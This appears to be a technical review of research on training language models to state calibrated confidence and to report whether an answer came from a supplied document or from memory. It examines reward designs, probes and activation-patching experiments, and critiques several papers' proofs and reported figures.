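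On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the second run instead raised accuracy from 54.2% to 77.4%. These percentages match 270 right answers out of 498 before training and 364 out of 470 after it, so the later figure leaves out 28 responses that the scoring program could not parse. Counting those as wrong gives 73.1%, still a gain of 19 points. Cacioli lists the trained model's new, shorter answer format as one possible reason for the gain. The control with shuffled labels cannot settle what caused the gain, because so few of its responses could be parsed.

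Output format can greatly affect accuracy, even without training. Tan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B the same BigMath problems with two prompts that differed mainly in the required output format. The model got 25.3% right when it had to write JSON, a structured data format, and 56.4% right when it had to put each part of its response between tags. The reinforcement learning runs started from a version that scored 25.0% and reached about 67%, so some of that gain may have come from overcoming a format that suited the model badly.

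### What RLVR does to confidence

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, rewarding only correctness, to see how objectives can conflict. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so it ended up almost equally confident in every response. Confidence here appears to be measured from token probabilities, not from a number the model states.

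Ma and colleagues also report that accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% with training, while ECE, averaged over five sets of problems, fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They define it as ECE restricted to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, so it can never be larger than ECE. The trained model's overconfidence is larger than its ECE, so the overconfidence figures cannot follow the stated definition.

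After GRPO, the ECE of stated confidence improved from 0.435 to 0.372, but its AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, which left it almost useless for ranking answers. Token-based confidence, by contrast, became higher and more uniform. Because the ECE of stated confidence improved, these measurements don't show a general loss of calibration.

### The argument for a gradient conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that training an overconfident model for accuracy works against training it for calibration. Suppose the model gives response *y* to a question with probability π(*y*). Let *R*(*y*) be 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let φ(*y*) be the confidence attached to it. The model's accuracy and average confidence on the question are

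*A* = Σ π(*y*)*R*(*y*) and *C* = Σ π(*y*)φ(*y*)

The calibration objective minimises a loss ℓ(*C*, *A*), which grows with *C* whenever *C* is above *A*. The proposition lists two assumptions:

1. The model is overconfident on the question, so *C* > *A*.
2. Right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so Cov(*R*, φ) > 0.

Ma and colleagues then take the direction that raises accuracy and the direction that lowers the calibration loss, and show that their inner product is

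−(∂ℓ/∂*C*) × Cov(*R*, φ)

Both factors are positive under the assumptions, so the inner product is negative, and a small step that improves one objective worsens the other. The inner product uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures a change in the weights by how much it changes the output distribution.

Suppose a model gives a right response half the time, with confidence 0.9, and a wrong one the other half, with confidence 0.7. Its accuracy is 0.5 and its average confidence is 0.8. If it can change only how often it gives each response, it can lower its average confidence only by giving the wrong one more often.

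However, the proof treats *A* as a fixed target when it differentiates the calibration loss. It cites a third assumption at this step, but the paper lists only two. If *A* can change as well, the conflict disappears for a squared loss. With ℓ = (*C* − *A*)², the inner product becomes

2(*C* − *A*)(Var(*R*) − Cov(*R*, φ))

This is never negative for an overconfident model, because the covariance of a 0-or-1 outcome with a confidence between 0 and 1 cannot exceed the variance of the outcome. In the example, raising accuracy to 0.60 also raises confidence to 0.82, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.22.

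The proposition also does not describe RLCR, which compares each confidence with the outcome of its own response. In the example, RLCR's Brier penalty is 0.01 for the right response and 0.49 for the wrong one, so it favours the right response. A squared-error penalty based on the group's accuracy of 0.5 would be 0.16 for the right response and 0.04 for the wrong one. Applying this penalty to the whole response would therefore teach the model to give the wrong answer more often.

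A model that writes its confidence after its answer can also improve calibration by keeping both answers equally frequent and changing only the numbers, for instance to 0.9 after the right answer and 0.1 after the wrong one. The formula still holds if *y* includes the confidence tokens, but the conflict then comes entirely from the part of the calibration gradient that changes how often the model gives each answer. If separate parameters controlled the answer and the confidence, removing that part would remove the conflict. In a real model they share weights, and the proposition does not establish whether training the confidence tokens alone would help or harm the answers.

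The assumption about covariance is also doubtful for stated confidence. It concerns the covariance across different responses to the same question, and confidence usually separates right from wrong answers less well there than across questions. Even across questions, the GRPO model's AUROC was only 0.532, so the covariance, and therefore the predicted conflict, would be small at that point.

### Separate rewards for separate tokens

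Ma and colleagues' remedy is DCPO, short for decoupled calibration policy optimisation. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. For each question it samples eight responses. The reasoning and answer get the usual reward of 1 or 0, and the confidence gets

−|*q* − (λ*g* + (1 − λ)*c*)|

where *g* is the share of the eight responses that are right, *c* is 1 or 0 for the response itself, and λ is 0.5. The algorithm standardises each reward separately within the group. A mask then applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the confidence reward only to the confidence tokens.

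If six of the eight responses are right, the confidence target is 87.5% for a right answer and 37.5% for a wrong one. Using the group's accuracy reduces noise, as sampled-accuracy labels do, and including the response's own outcome trains the model to distinguish between answers to the same question.

As Tan and colleagues point out, this reward is not a proper scoring rule. Because it uses an absolute difference, it favours the more likely of the two targets rather than their average. If six of eight responses in a group are right, a model that cannot tell the right ones from the wrong ones gets the highest average reward by stating 87.5% confidence every time, although only 75% of the responses are right. Ma and colleagues prove that the best average confidence under their approach equals accuracy, but their proof assumes a strictly proper score, so it does not cover the reward they use.

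DCPO worked well in practice. The next table shows results averaged over five sets of mathematics problems or three sets of programming problems. GRPO's ECE for Qwen3-8B is based on the model's token probabilities, while the ECE for RLCR and DCPO is based on stated confidence.

| Model and task | GRPO accuracy | RLCR accuracy | DCPO accuracy | GRPO ECE | RLCR ECE | DCPO ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
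| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.248 | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 64.3% | 59.8% | 64.5% | 0.217 | 0.140 | 0.135 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 14.1% | 10.6% | 14.1% | 0.550 | 0.334 | 0.315 |
| Qwen3-8B, programming | 51.4% | 48.2% | 51.5% | 0.287 | 0.186 | 0.175 |

DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy in every row and had a much lower ECE. Its calibration was only slightly better than RLCR's, so its main advantage over RLCR was 3 to 5 points of accuracy. DCPO also did not lengthen the responses. Qwen3-8B averaged about 1,290 tokens after DCPO and 1,300 after GRPO.

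An ablation gives more direct evidence than the proposition. When Ma and colleagues removed the decoupling, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on mathematics fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and its ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. Combining the objectives therefore worsened both accuracy and calibration.

Masking may not fully isolate the answers from the confidence training, though. Changing λ alters only the confidence targets, yet accuracy varied between 58.7% and 61.1% as λ went from 0 to 1. Either the confidence training affected the reasoning through the shared weights, or accuracy varies by about two points from run to run. The choice of target also affected calibration. ECE was 0.138 when the target was only the response's own outcome and 0.209 when it was only the group's accuracy.

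### Does RLCR cost accuracy?

For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, RLCR was 4.3 percentage points less accurate than DCPO and 3.9 less accurate than GRPO. Tan and colleagues found a smaller drop with Qwen2.5-3B. Across ten combinations of dataset and difficulty, RLCR was at most 2.1 points below training on correctness alone. On HotpotQA-Modified, Qwen3-4B lost 3.7 points on medium questions and 2.5 on hard ones, while Gemma 4 E2B gained 1.2 and 4.1. Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement.

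| | Ma and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B, Gemma 4 E2B |
| Test questions | Mathematics and programming benchmarks separate from the training sets | New questions from the training datasets |
| Weights trained | Probably all | LoRA, rank 32 |
| Steps | About 120 for mathematics, 90 for programming | 60 to 500 |
| Division by the group's standard deviation | Yes for GRPO and DCPO, not stated for RLCR | No |
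| Correctness-only model also trained to write a confidence | No | Yes |

In the last row, Ma and colleagues' GRPO model was asked to add a confidence, and its accuracy fell from 60.4% to 57.4%, only 0.9 points above RLCR. Against GRPO with this prompt, RLCR was ahead on MATH-500 and two sets from the AMC competition, and behind on the two AIME sets. This comparison may favor RLCR because the GRPO model had not trained with that prompt. Tan and colleagues avoid the problem by using the same prompt and format for every reward.

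The prompt cannot explain the gap between RLCR and DCPO, because both used the same one. For Qwen3-8B, the gap comes entirely from small competition sets, since both methods scored 90.2% on MATH-500. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the 8.8-point difference is about 11 of 120 responses. But RLCR also trailed DCPO on MATH-500 by 1.6 points for Qwen3-14B and by 7.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

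If the RLCR runs divided by the standard deviation, that could be part of the cause. Suppose all eight responses to a question are right, four with confidence 0.90 and four with 0.95. A correctness reward would be the same for all eight and provide no training signal. The RLCR rewards are 0.9900 and 0.9975, and dividing by their standard deviation turns this difference into scores of −1 and +1, which apply to whole responses, including the reasoning. If all eight are wrong, the same division strongly reinforces the reasoning of the least confident responses. Damani and colleagues' original RLCR runs left the division out.

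The RLCR reward itself may also slow learning on hard problems. At a stated confidence of 10%, the reward for a right answer is only 0.2 higher than for a wrong one, compared with 1 when the reward depends only on correctness. This would fit the larger losses on AIME, where low confidence is often appropriate.

Tan and colleagues' experiments are the better test of the reward's effect, because their control differs only in the reward. They suggest that RLCR usually lowers accuracy by zero to four points. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that the drop can be larger on difficult problems. Repeating their RLCR runs with and without the division would show how much of that drop comes from the algorithm.

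### Accuracy before and after training

The next table gives one result for each of the main methods. The "control" column shows accuracy after similar training without the method's confidence objective, where such a run exists. The ConfTuner figures come from Xi and colleagues' run, and the others from each method's own paper.

| Method | Model and test | Before | After | Control | Other influences on the change |
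|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSFT | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 68.7% | 71.3% | – | Longer responses with more checking |
| Cacioli's fine-tuning | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 57.2% | 49.7% | – | Similar loss without wrong answers in the training set |
| ConfTuner | Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 72.9% | 73.7% | – | Difference within sampling error |
| Probe-SD | Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 72.9% | 74.9% | 74.7% | Starts from the base checkpoint |
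| RLCM | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, mathematics | 54.3% | 61.8% | 62.1% | Rewards correctness |
| RLCR | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 39.7% | 62.1% | 63.0% | Rewards correctness |
| DCPO | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 49.0% | 60.8% | 60.4% | Rewards correctness; only DCPO's own score includes a confidence prompt |

For the reinforcement learning methods, accuracy rises from "before" to "after" mostly because training rewards right answers. The comparison with the control is more informative, and those differences are all below one point. ConfTuner's small gain did not appear in its original tests, where average accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.3 points.

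Probe-SD's accuracy gain comes from its starting checkpoint, and for the smaller Ministral-3-8B, the training itself may lower accuracy. On TriviaQA, the original reasoning model scored 66.4%, Probe-SD trained from the base checkpoint scored 69.3%, and Probe-SD trained from the reasoning model scored 64.4%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the two-point drop from the original model's score could be noise.

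### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Masking has the best support. The DCPO ablation favours it, and it prevented the collapse in accuracy that Damani and colleagues saw when they rewarded confidence alone. The mask controls which tokens a reward acts on, but not how the shared weights change. For example, CSFT's loss covered only the confidence tokens, but the model still started writing longer responses.

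Separate rewards let the mask give each part of the response its own signal. They also let the algorithm standardise the correctness reward on its own, so differences in stated confidence cannot change the score for the reasoning. Ma and colleagues removed the separate rewards and the mask together, so their ablation does not show how much each contributes to the benefit. Separating the rewards also does not make the confidence reward a proper scoring rule, so that needs to be checked separately.

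The evidence for a KL term is narrower. CSFT needed one to preserve accuracy only when the model stated its confidence before its answer. DCPO kept GRPO's accuracy with its KL coefficient set to zero, so a KL term is not essential with masking. Ma and colleagues did not test whether a KL term would have preserved RLCR's accuracy.

Low-rank updates (LoRA) do not protect accuracy by themselves. Cacioli's model lost 7.5 points of accuracy with LoRA at rank 16. Tan and colleagues used rank 32, and their models trained on the Brier score alone still learned to fail on almost every question. LoRA does protect the answers when it is active only for the confidence question, as in Kapoor and colleagues' method.

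## Training a model to say where its answer came from

A user can judge from a calibrated confidence how far to trust an answer, but not where the answer came from. Suppose a user gives a model a document stating that Glasgow became a European City of Culture in 1990, a fact the model had already learned during pretraining. The model answers "Glasgow". If the user then asks whether the answer came from the document or from the model's memory, the model's reply is a source report.

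Knowing where an answer came from matters most when the document is supposed to be the authority. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, give the example of Air Canada, which had to pay a customer after its chatbot described a refund rule that did not exist. A warning that the rule came from the model's memory would have been a reason to check the airline's policy.

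A source report identifies the source the model used. Whether the document supports the answer is a separate question, which anyone can check by reading it. The document supports "Glasgow" even if the model ignored it. For answers from memory, a user might also ask which training document the model learned the fact from. Most training methods in this area address support or training documents, because both are easier to label than which source the model used.

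### Labels when the text does not show the source

*When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a simple rule that attributes a sentence in the answer to the model's memory if it contains information missing from the document. This works when the model adds information, but in the Glasgow example the rule would always attribute the answer to the document.

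Another approach sets the document against the model's memory. If the document says Liverpool and the model knows Glasgow, the answer reveals the source. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) does this with capital cities and computes the label as

label = whichever of the two answers has the higher log *P*(answer | prompt)

Brink and colleagues object that such labels confuse where an answer came from with how the model resolves contradictions. A probe trained on these labels may detect the contradiction, which is absent when the document is right and the model already knows the fact.

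Their own dataset, AttriWiki, makes only one source available at a time. They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages and chose up to three named entities per passage. They counted a name as known if the model could produce it without the passage in response to at least one of three prompts.

GPT-4o-mini removed every mention of known names from the passage, so the model had to answer from memory. Unknown names stayed in the passage, so the model had to read them there. GPT-4o-mini removed a different entity from those passages so that signs of editing would not reveal the label. Each prompt ended with a cue such as "The [description] is called". The procedure produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

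### What the probes detect

Brink and colleagues trained a linear probe on a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers, at the first token of the answer. They measured macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for each of the two sources and averages the two scores. The table gives the probe's results, with ranges covering the three models.

| Test | Source that could supply the answer | Result |
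|---|---|---|
| New AttriWiki articles | One at a time | Macro-F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 |
| SQuAD questions the model could not answer alone | Document | 92% to 99.6% labelled document |
| WebQuestions, with no document | Memory | 96% to 99.6% labelled memory |
| Known facts with an unrelated passage | Memory | 92% labelled memory |
| Document contradicts memory | Both, with different answers | Macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 |
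| Document and memory agree | Both, with the same answer | 87.1% labelled document |

Averaging over layers improved the probe's score, which was only about 0.84 on AttriWiki with the final layer alone. Reading the last token of the entity's name instead of the first answer token raised the layer-weighted probe's score to between 0.94 and 0.96.

These scores show that the hidden states separate the two conditions, but the conditions also differ in whether the passage contains the answer. By design, it does in every document example and in no memory example. Someone could therefore label AttriWiki's examples from the prompt and answer alone, by checking whether the answer appears in the passage. Brink and colleagues' text-only classifiers reached a macro-F1 of only 0.65 to 0.68, but one used word counts and the other used general text embeddings, and neither was built to make that check.

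A decoy test suggests that the probe partly relies on this cue. When an unrelated passage contained the answer's exact words, the linear probe scored 0.724, where 0.5 is chance. A small neural network, which had done slightly better than the linear probe on AttriWiki, fell to 0.541.

The contradiction test is better evidence that the probe detects whether the model uses the document. In this test, the document always contains a relevant statement, so the probe cannot predict which answer the model will give from the statement's presence alone. Without training on contradictions, the probe scored higher than an earlier one by Tighidet and colleagues, which was trained on them and scored between 0.64 and 0.76.

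Knowing the source can also help find errors. Errors were up to about 70% more frequent when a question required memory but the probe indicated that the model had relied on an irrelevant passage, and about 30% more frequent when the answer was in the document but the probe indicated memory. However, many answers from the appropriate source were also wrong.

### When the document and memory agree

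The 87.1% in the last row comes from the probe, and there are no independent labels to check it against. Brink and colleagues take this figure as evidence that the probe does more than detect whether the model knows the fact. However, a probe that detected only whether the passage supports the answer would also label most of these cases "document".

Either source alone would have been enough, which is part of the difficulty. The model would still answer "Glasgow" from memory if someone deleted the document, and from the document if someone could erase the memory. Removing one source at a time therefore suggests that neither mattered.

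Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested whether four attribution methods can identify passages that match knowledge in a model's weights. These methods score each part of a document by its contribution to the answer. The researchers fine-tuned models on cybersecurity texts and then asked questions with six passages each, three from those texts and three from texts the models had not seen. The best method got 52% right, when guessing would get 50%.

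The test kept only questions that the fine-tuned model, but not the original model, answered correctly without any passages. Removing an unseen passage may therefore have changed the answer as little as removing a familiar one, which would help explain the near-chance result. The labels also record whether a passage was in the fine-tuning texts, not whether the model answered from memory. Since these methods are not trained probes, the result does not show that hidden states lack the information.

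Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked at the hidden states directly. They ran a model with and without a document and measured, at each layer ℓ, how far the document moved the last token's hidden state in a chosen direction *v*:

shift = (*h*ℓ with document − *h*ℓ without document) · *v*ℓ

A classifier then used features built mainly on these shifts to predict whether the document had been in the model's pretraining data. Across nine models, its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.95, while the best measure based on the document's token probabilities reached 0.55 to 0.60. Removing the features based on the output changed the average AUROC by less than 0.01, so nearly all the signal came from the hidden states.

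This still does not identify the source of an answer. A model can take an answer from the document in front of it even if it has seen that document before, and Yu and colleagues say that their method does not certify which source a given answer came from. The classifier may also be detecting a document's date rather than its familiarity, because the familiar documents were Wikipedia texts from before March 2017 and the unfamiliar ones were from after February 2018. Matching the topics of the two groups changed AUROC by at most 0.06, but it did not remove the difference in date.

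On another Wikipedia set, from the MIMIR benchmark, the method performed at chance, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in where the two groups of documents came from. Such a difference would normally make the groups easier to separate, so the failure could also mean that part of the original signal came from the dates.

### Teaching a model to cite its training documents

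Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, trained a model to name the training document behind an answer from memory. Each document gets an identifier, and training has two stages. The first continues pretraining on documents with their identifiers inserted and maximises

Σ log *P*(document text with identifier)

The second fine-tunes the model on questions *z*, answers *r* and identifiers *c*, and maximises

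Σ [log *P*(*r* | *z*) + log *P*(*c* | *r*, *z*)]

The second stage used questions about only half of the documents. The test questions covered the other half, so the model had to apply its citing skill to documents it had seen only in pretraining.

Khalifa and colleagues used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and 100,000 synthetic documents containing facts about invented people. One document states where Lora Johnston works and gives facts about three other people. Its identifier, "bro-goo-aus-joh", combines the first three letters of each person's surname. When asked where Johnston works, the model should give her employer and then this identifier.

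Placing the identifier once at the beginning or end of a document gave poor citations for the test documents. With the identifier at the end, the model learns to produce it after reading the whole document, but a question supplies only one fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence fixed this. The model then answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and ranked the right identifier first for 47.3% of those answers, so it got both right on about 42% of all questions.

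Surname identifiers might give the model a clue, because the question contains one of the names. But with random eight-digit identifiers, the right one still came first for 39.8% of correct answers. The training texts had to include several versions of each document with the sentences in different orders. Repeating the facts in other documents improved the answers but not the citations.

Repeating the identifiers made the pretraining texts about 80% longer. It also gave the worst perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts text) on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A shorter version puts the identifier once at the end and trains the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. Its perplexity was better than with repetition but still worse than without identifiers, and the model has to write more text for every answer. Khalifa and colleagues judge these drawbacks acceptable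 overall, but the experiment is too small to show how serious they would be for a large model trained on real text.

In these documents, each fact appears only once, so the document that supports an answer is also the one the model learned it from. On the web, the fact that Glasgow was a City of Culture appears on thousands of pages. A model could learn to cite one of them even if that page had no particular influence on its answer. The method also does not address the choice between a supplied document and memory, because its questions come without a document.

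### Losses for source reports

Few published losses appear to train a model directly to report the source of its answer. *DisentQA* (2022) comes close by training a model to give two labelled answers, one from the document and one from memory. For example, if the document gives Liverpool and the original dataset gives Glasgow, the target output lists Liverpool as the document's answer and Glasgow as the answer from memory. This assumes that the model learned at least some of the dataset's facts in pretraining. When the document also gives Glasgow, both answers are the same, and the output does not show which source the model would have used for a single answer.

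More recent work uses reinforcement learning to reward citations. *GenProve* (2026) trains a model with GRPO to label each sentence it writes with a source document, a sentence number and a relation, such as quotation or inference. The reward combines a score for content with a score for how well the citations match those in a reference answer. A model would earn full credit for citing the right sentence even if it wrote "Glasgow" from memory.

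*TRACER* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that call tools. The reward is zero if the answer is wrong or the citations fail a check against the tools' outputs. Otherwise, part of the reward depends on the share of tool calls that the answer cites. This scheme discourages invented citations and perhaps unnecessary tool calls, but it also rewards citing a tool whose output made no difference to the answer.

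A more direct loss is easy to write down. After each AttriWiki example, a program could ask for the source and train the model on

−log *P*(correct source label | document, question, answer)

The model could reach a low loss by checking whether the answer appears in the document. It would then have learned to report whether the document supports the answer, rather than whether the answer came from the document. Relabelling training texts with a probe's estimates, as Probe-SD does for confidence, would have the same weakness if the probe also detects support. Whether either method could work depends on what determines the model's report of its source.

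### What an untrained source report depends on

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, tested three hypotheses about how models with no special training for source reports identify where an answer came from. When asked about the source, the model might look at the document again, compare its answer with its own knowledge, or use information stored while it was answering.

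The experiments edit the key-value cache. A model stores a key vector and a value vector at each layer for every token it processes. When it processes later tokens, it uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens to attend to and retrieves information from their values. The vectors stored for the same question can therefore differ depending on the document before it.

Afendulev and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on simple facts, such as the capital of France. They gave the model a document that stated the true answer, a false one, an irrelevant fact or something neutral, such as a sentence about snow. They instructed the model to use the document if it was relevant, even if it contradicted the model's knowledge. After the model answered, they edited the cache and asked whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge.

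| Hypothesis | Edit made after the answer | Expected effect on the report | Reports that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report depends on the document available when the user asks | Remove or replace the document | Changes | 0% |
| The report depends on comparing the answer's text with memory | Replace the stored state of the question and answer, but keep their words | None | 100% |
| The report depends on state stored while answering | The same replacement | Changes | 100% |

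In the document test, a model read "The capital of France is Tokyo" and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then replaced that document with an irrelevant one, but the model still reported the document as its source. It could quote the new document when asked, so the replacement had worked. When the model answered "Paris" from memory and the researchers then added a document that stated "Paris", its reported source did not change either.

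The replacement in the last two rows used pairs of runs with the same question and answer but different documents. One run might answer "Paris" after a document that said so, and the other after the sentence about snow. Copying the stored state of the question and answer from one run into the other made the second run's report match the first's in every case, in all four models. Copying from a run with the same kind of document did not change the report. On Wikipedia paragraphs, the report matched the run the state came from in at least 97.2% of cases.

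These results rule out the first two hypotheses as complete explanations, though both kinds of information may contribute to the stored state. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues similarly found that a model's stated confidence depends partly on an assessment stored just after the answer.

For each layer of the two smaller models, Afendulev and colleagues computed one direction for the question and one for the answer. They used the average difference between value vectors after supporting documents and after irrelevant ones. Moving the stored values along these directions at a fixed strength reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports, while random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. The directions also worked for types of fact not used to compute them. Reproducing the copying effect also required similar directions for the keys. Copying only the components along both sets of directions changed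 97.9% of reports in OLMo-3-7B and all of them in Qwen3-8B. Copying the value components alone changed every report from memory to the document, but changed only 2.1% from the document to memory in OLMo-3-7B and 31.6% in Qwen3-8B.

Moving the values along their directions while the model was answering could also change the answer. When a document contradicted the model's memory, this switched the answer from the document's to the remembered one in 71% of cases for OLMo-3-7B and 51% for Qwen3-8B, against the prompt's instructions. It switched the answer from the remembered one to the document's in 85% of cases for OLMo and 73% for Qwen. Moving the values along random directions switched at most 4.1% of answers, except from the remembered answer to the document's in OLMo, where it switched 24%. The stored state is therefore connected to the choice of source.

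The model's source reports are not necessarily accurate. The researchers kept only runs in which the model gave both the expected answer and the expected report. When the document and the model's memory both gave Paris as the answer, the researchers expected the model to report the document as its source, but they had no independent evidence that it had used the document.

The stored state might also record that the document contained an answer, whether or not the model used it. This reading fits the results from three of the four models, where copying only the question's state changed 75% to 100% of reports, while copying only the answer's state changed at most 3%. The question's state is complete before the answer begins, although the model may have settled on a source by then.

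Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities by giving the model the same false document with different instructions, so that it answered once from the document and once from memory. In the runs they kept, the model's report of its source changed with the source. But the instructions and the answer had changed too, so the report could have depended on either of those instead, and they leave the question open.

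A loss that trains a model to report its source would need labels that distinguish documents the model used from documents that contained the answer but weren't used. AttriWiki's labels can't make this distinction, because the model used every document that contained the answer. Documents that contradict what the model learned in training can separate the two cases, but the model can then infer the source by comparing its answer with the document.

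## Testing whether the trained confidence draws on the model's own state

A model could learn to report its sources by checking whether the answer appears in the document. Confidence training allows a similar shortcut, because a model can lower its ECE by learning which kinds of question are hard, without using any information about its own knowledge.

Suppose half of a model's questions ask for capital cities, which it answers correctly 90% of the time, and the other half ask for the spouses of minor politicians, which it answers correctly 20% of the time. If the model learns to state 90% for every capital and 20% for every spouse, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.85. Anyone who knew the two averages could state the same numbers without access to the model. If later training taught the model some of the spouses' names, its confidence in those answers would stay at 20%.

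Every number a model writes comes from its hidden states, including a confidence score based only on the topic. The test should therefore check whether the stated confidence contains information about this particular model's knowledge that another reader could not get from the question and answer. Cacioli's shuffled-label control does not rule out confidence based only on the topic, because shuffling also breaks the link between topic and difficulty.

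### Copying hidden states between runs

Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects the output by replacing it. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on one input and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position.
2. Start a second run, with a different input or a different version of the model, and overwrite the hidden state at the same place with the saved one.
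3. Let the later layers finish the calculation and record the stated confidence.
4. Repeat the procedure at a control position that should not matter.

If the confidence in the second run moves towards that of the first, the copied state carries something that helps determine it.

Kumaran and colleagues used a variant of this test on a model without confidence training. They replaced the vectors that enter the first layer for the answer's tokens with averages from 100 other trials, which removed the information about the answer. They then restored the original hidden state at one layer and position, such as the newline after the answer, and measured how much of the original confidence came back. The control position was the token right after the newline.

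Cacioli's self-published 2026 preprint *Making LLMs Say What They Know* applies patching to models trained with PT-CSFT, which fine-tunes a model on a linear probe's estimates. It tests eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on trivia, grade-school mathematics and science questions. Before training, the models stated 95% to 99% confidence on average, while the probes had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 in seven of the eight. The LoRA updates did not change how the final hidden state is converted to token probabilities, so the training had to work by changing the hidden states.

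In the models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the trained confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. Its AUROC, averaged over six runs per model, was 0.836 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.801 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.771 for Mistral 7B. A recovery above 100% means the trained confidence ranked answers better than the probe that supplied its labels. The model must have used something the linear probe missed, which could be a non-linear signal in its hidden states or a cue in the text.

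The result was weaker at 70 billion parameters. A two-stage training schedule closed 66% of the gap and reached an AUROC of 0.797, but only when confidence was computed from the probabilities of the confidence tokens. For example, a program that reads a probability of 0.6 on "90" and 0.4 on "50" can record a confidence of 74, while the user sees only "90".

Cacioli patched the hidden state at the token where the model states its confidence. The forward direction presumably copies states from the trained model into the original one, and the reverse direction does the opposite. The reported effect was 91% forward and 89% in reverse, while patching in the middle of the question left discrimination at chance. The effect grew almost steadily with layer depth (rank correlation 0.976). The intervention left 83% of answers unchanged.

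These results support the preprint's claim that training improves how information reaches the confidence token. They are much weaker evidence about what that information is. At the last layer, the hidden state at this position determines the probabilities for the next token, so copying it would transfer the stated confidence whatever that confidence was based on. I would also expect the effect to grow towards the last layer in any model. A model that had learned only topic averages would probably pass the same test.

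The control position is also weak, because a token in the middle of the question comes before the model has processed the whole question. Kumaran and colleagues use a stricter control, right next to the position of interest. A more informative experiment would change the model's knowledge instead of copying its confidence. After confidence training, researchers could teach the model half of a set of similar facts, without any confidence labels. If stated confidence then rose only for the facts it had learned, topic averages could not explain the difference.

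Steering has the same limitation as patching. Miao and Ungar also take their target from a probe that reads the hidden state before the model begins to answer, so the target cannot depend on which answer the model gives.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* compares the confidence Llama-3.1-8B reports with a measure closer to the model's own state, its uncertainty among the answer options in a separate run. The two already matched better than chance in the pretrained model, and the match improved after instruction tuning and again after LoRA fine-tuning. Intervening on the relevant directions in the hidden states changed the reported confidence and mostly preserved accuracy. Part of the match could still come from the general difficulty of the questions, since those that make one model uncertain often make others uncertain too.

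### Where training changes the model

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, looked for the places where confidence training changes a model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in two ways, once to state a confidence after its answer and once to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. For a stated confidence *q*, the reward is the same as RLCR's:

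2*q* − *q*² for a right answer, and −*q*² for a wrong one

Average stated confidence fell from 86.9% to 40.3%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score improved from 0.504 to 0.166. Stating 35.8% for every answer would give 0.230, so the model also learned to separate right answers from wrong ones. Guo and colleagues report that ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, but the first figure cannot be an ordinary ECE on these answers. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which was 0.52 for the original model. In the paper's other evaluations, the trained model's overall ECE ranged from 0.036 to 0.133.

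Results for individual question sets are more relevant to the shortcut:

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.0% | 0.164 | 70% | 34% |
| HotpotQA | 35.6% | 0.085 | 53% | 29% |
| MuSiQue | 14.4% | 0.089 | 39% | 21% |
| Natural Questions | 48.2% | 0.033 | 58% | 43% |
| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 0.211 | 55% | 33% |

If the model had learned only how hard each set is, the last two columns would be equal, but they differ by 15 to 36 points. The model also estimated the difficulty of whole sets rather poorly. The figures imply an average confidence of about 48% on TriviaQA and 50% on Natural Questions, although it got far more of the TriviaQA questions right. However, each set contains easier and harder questions, and the model could have learned to distinguish them by their wording.

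Training made confidence less variable between answers to the same question and more informative about the question itself. The standard deviation within a question fell from 12 to 6 points, and the correlation between confidence and the share of sampled answers that were right rose from 0.18 to 0.52. Both changes would happen if the model had learned to report whether it knows the subject or if it had learned to estimate the question's difficulty.

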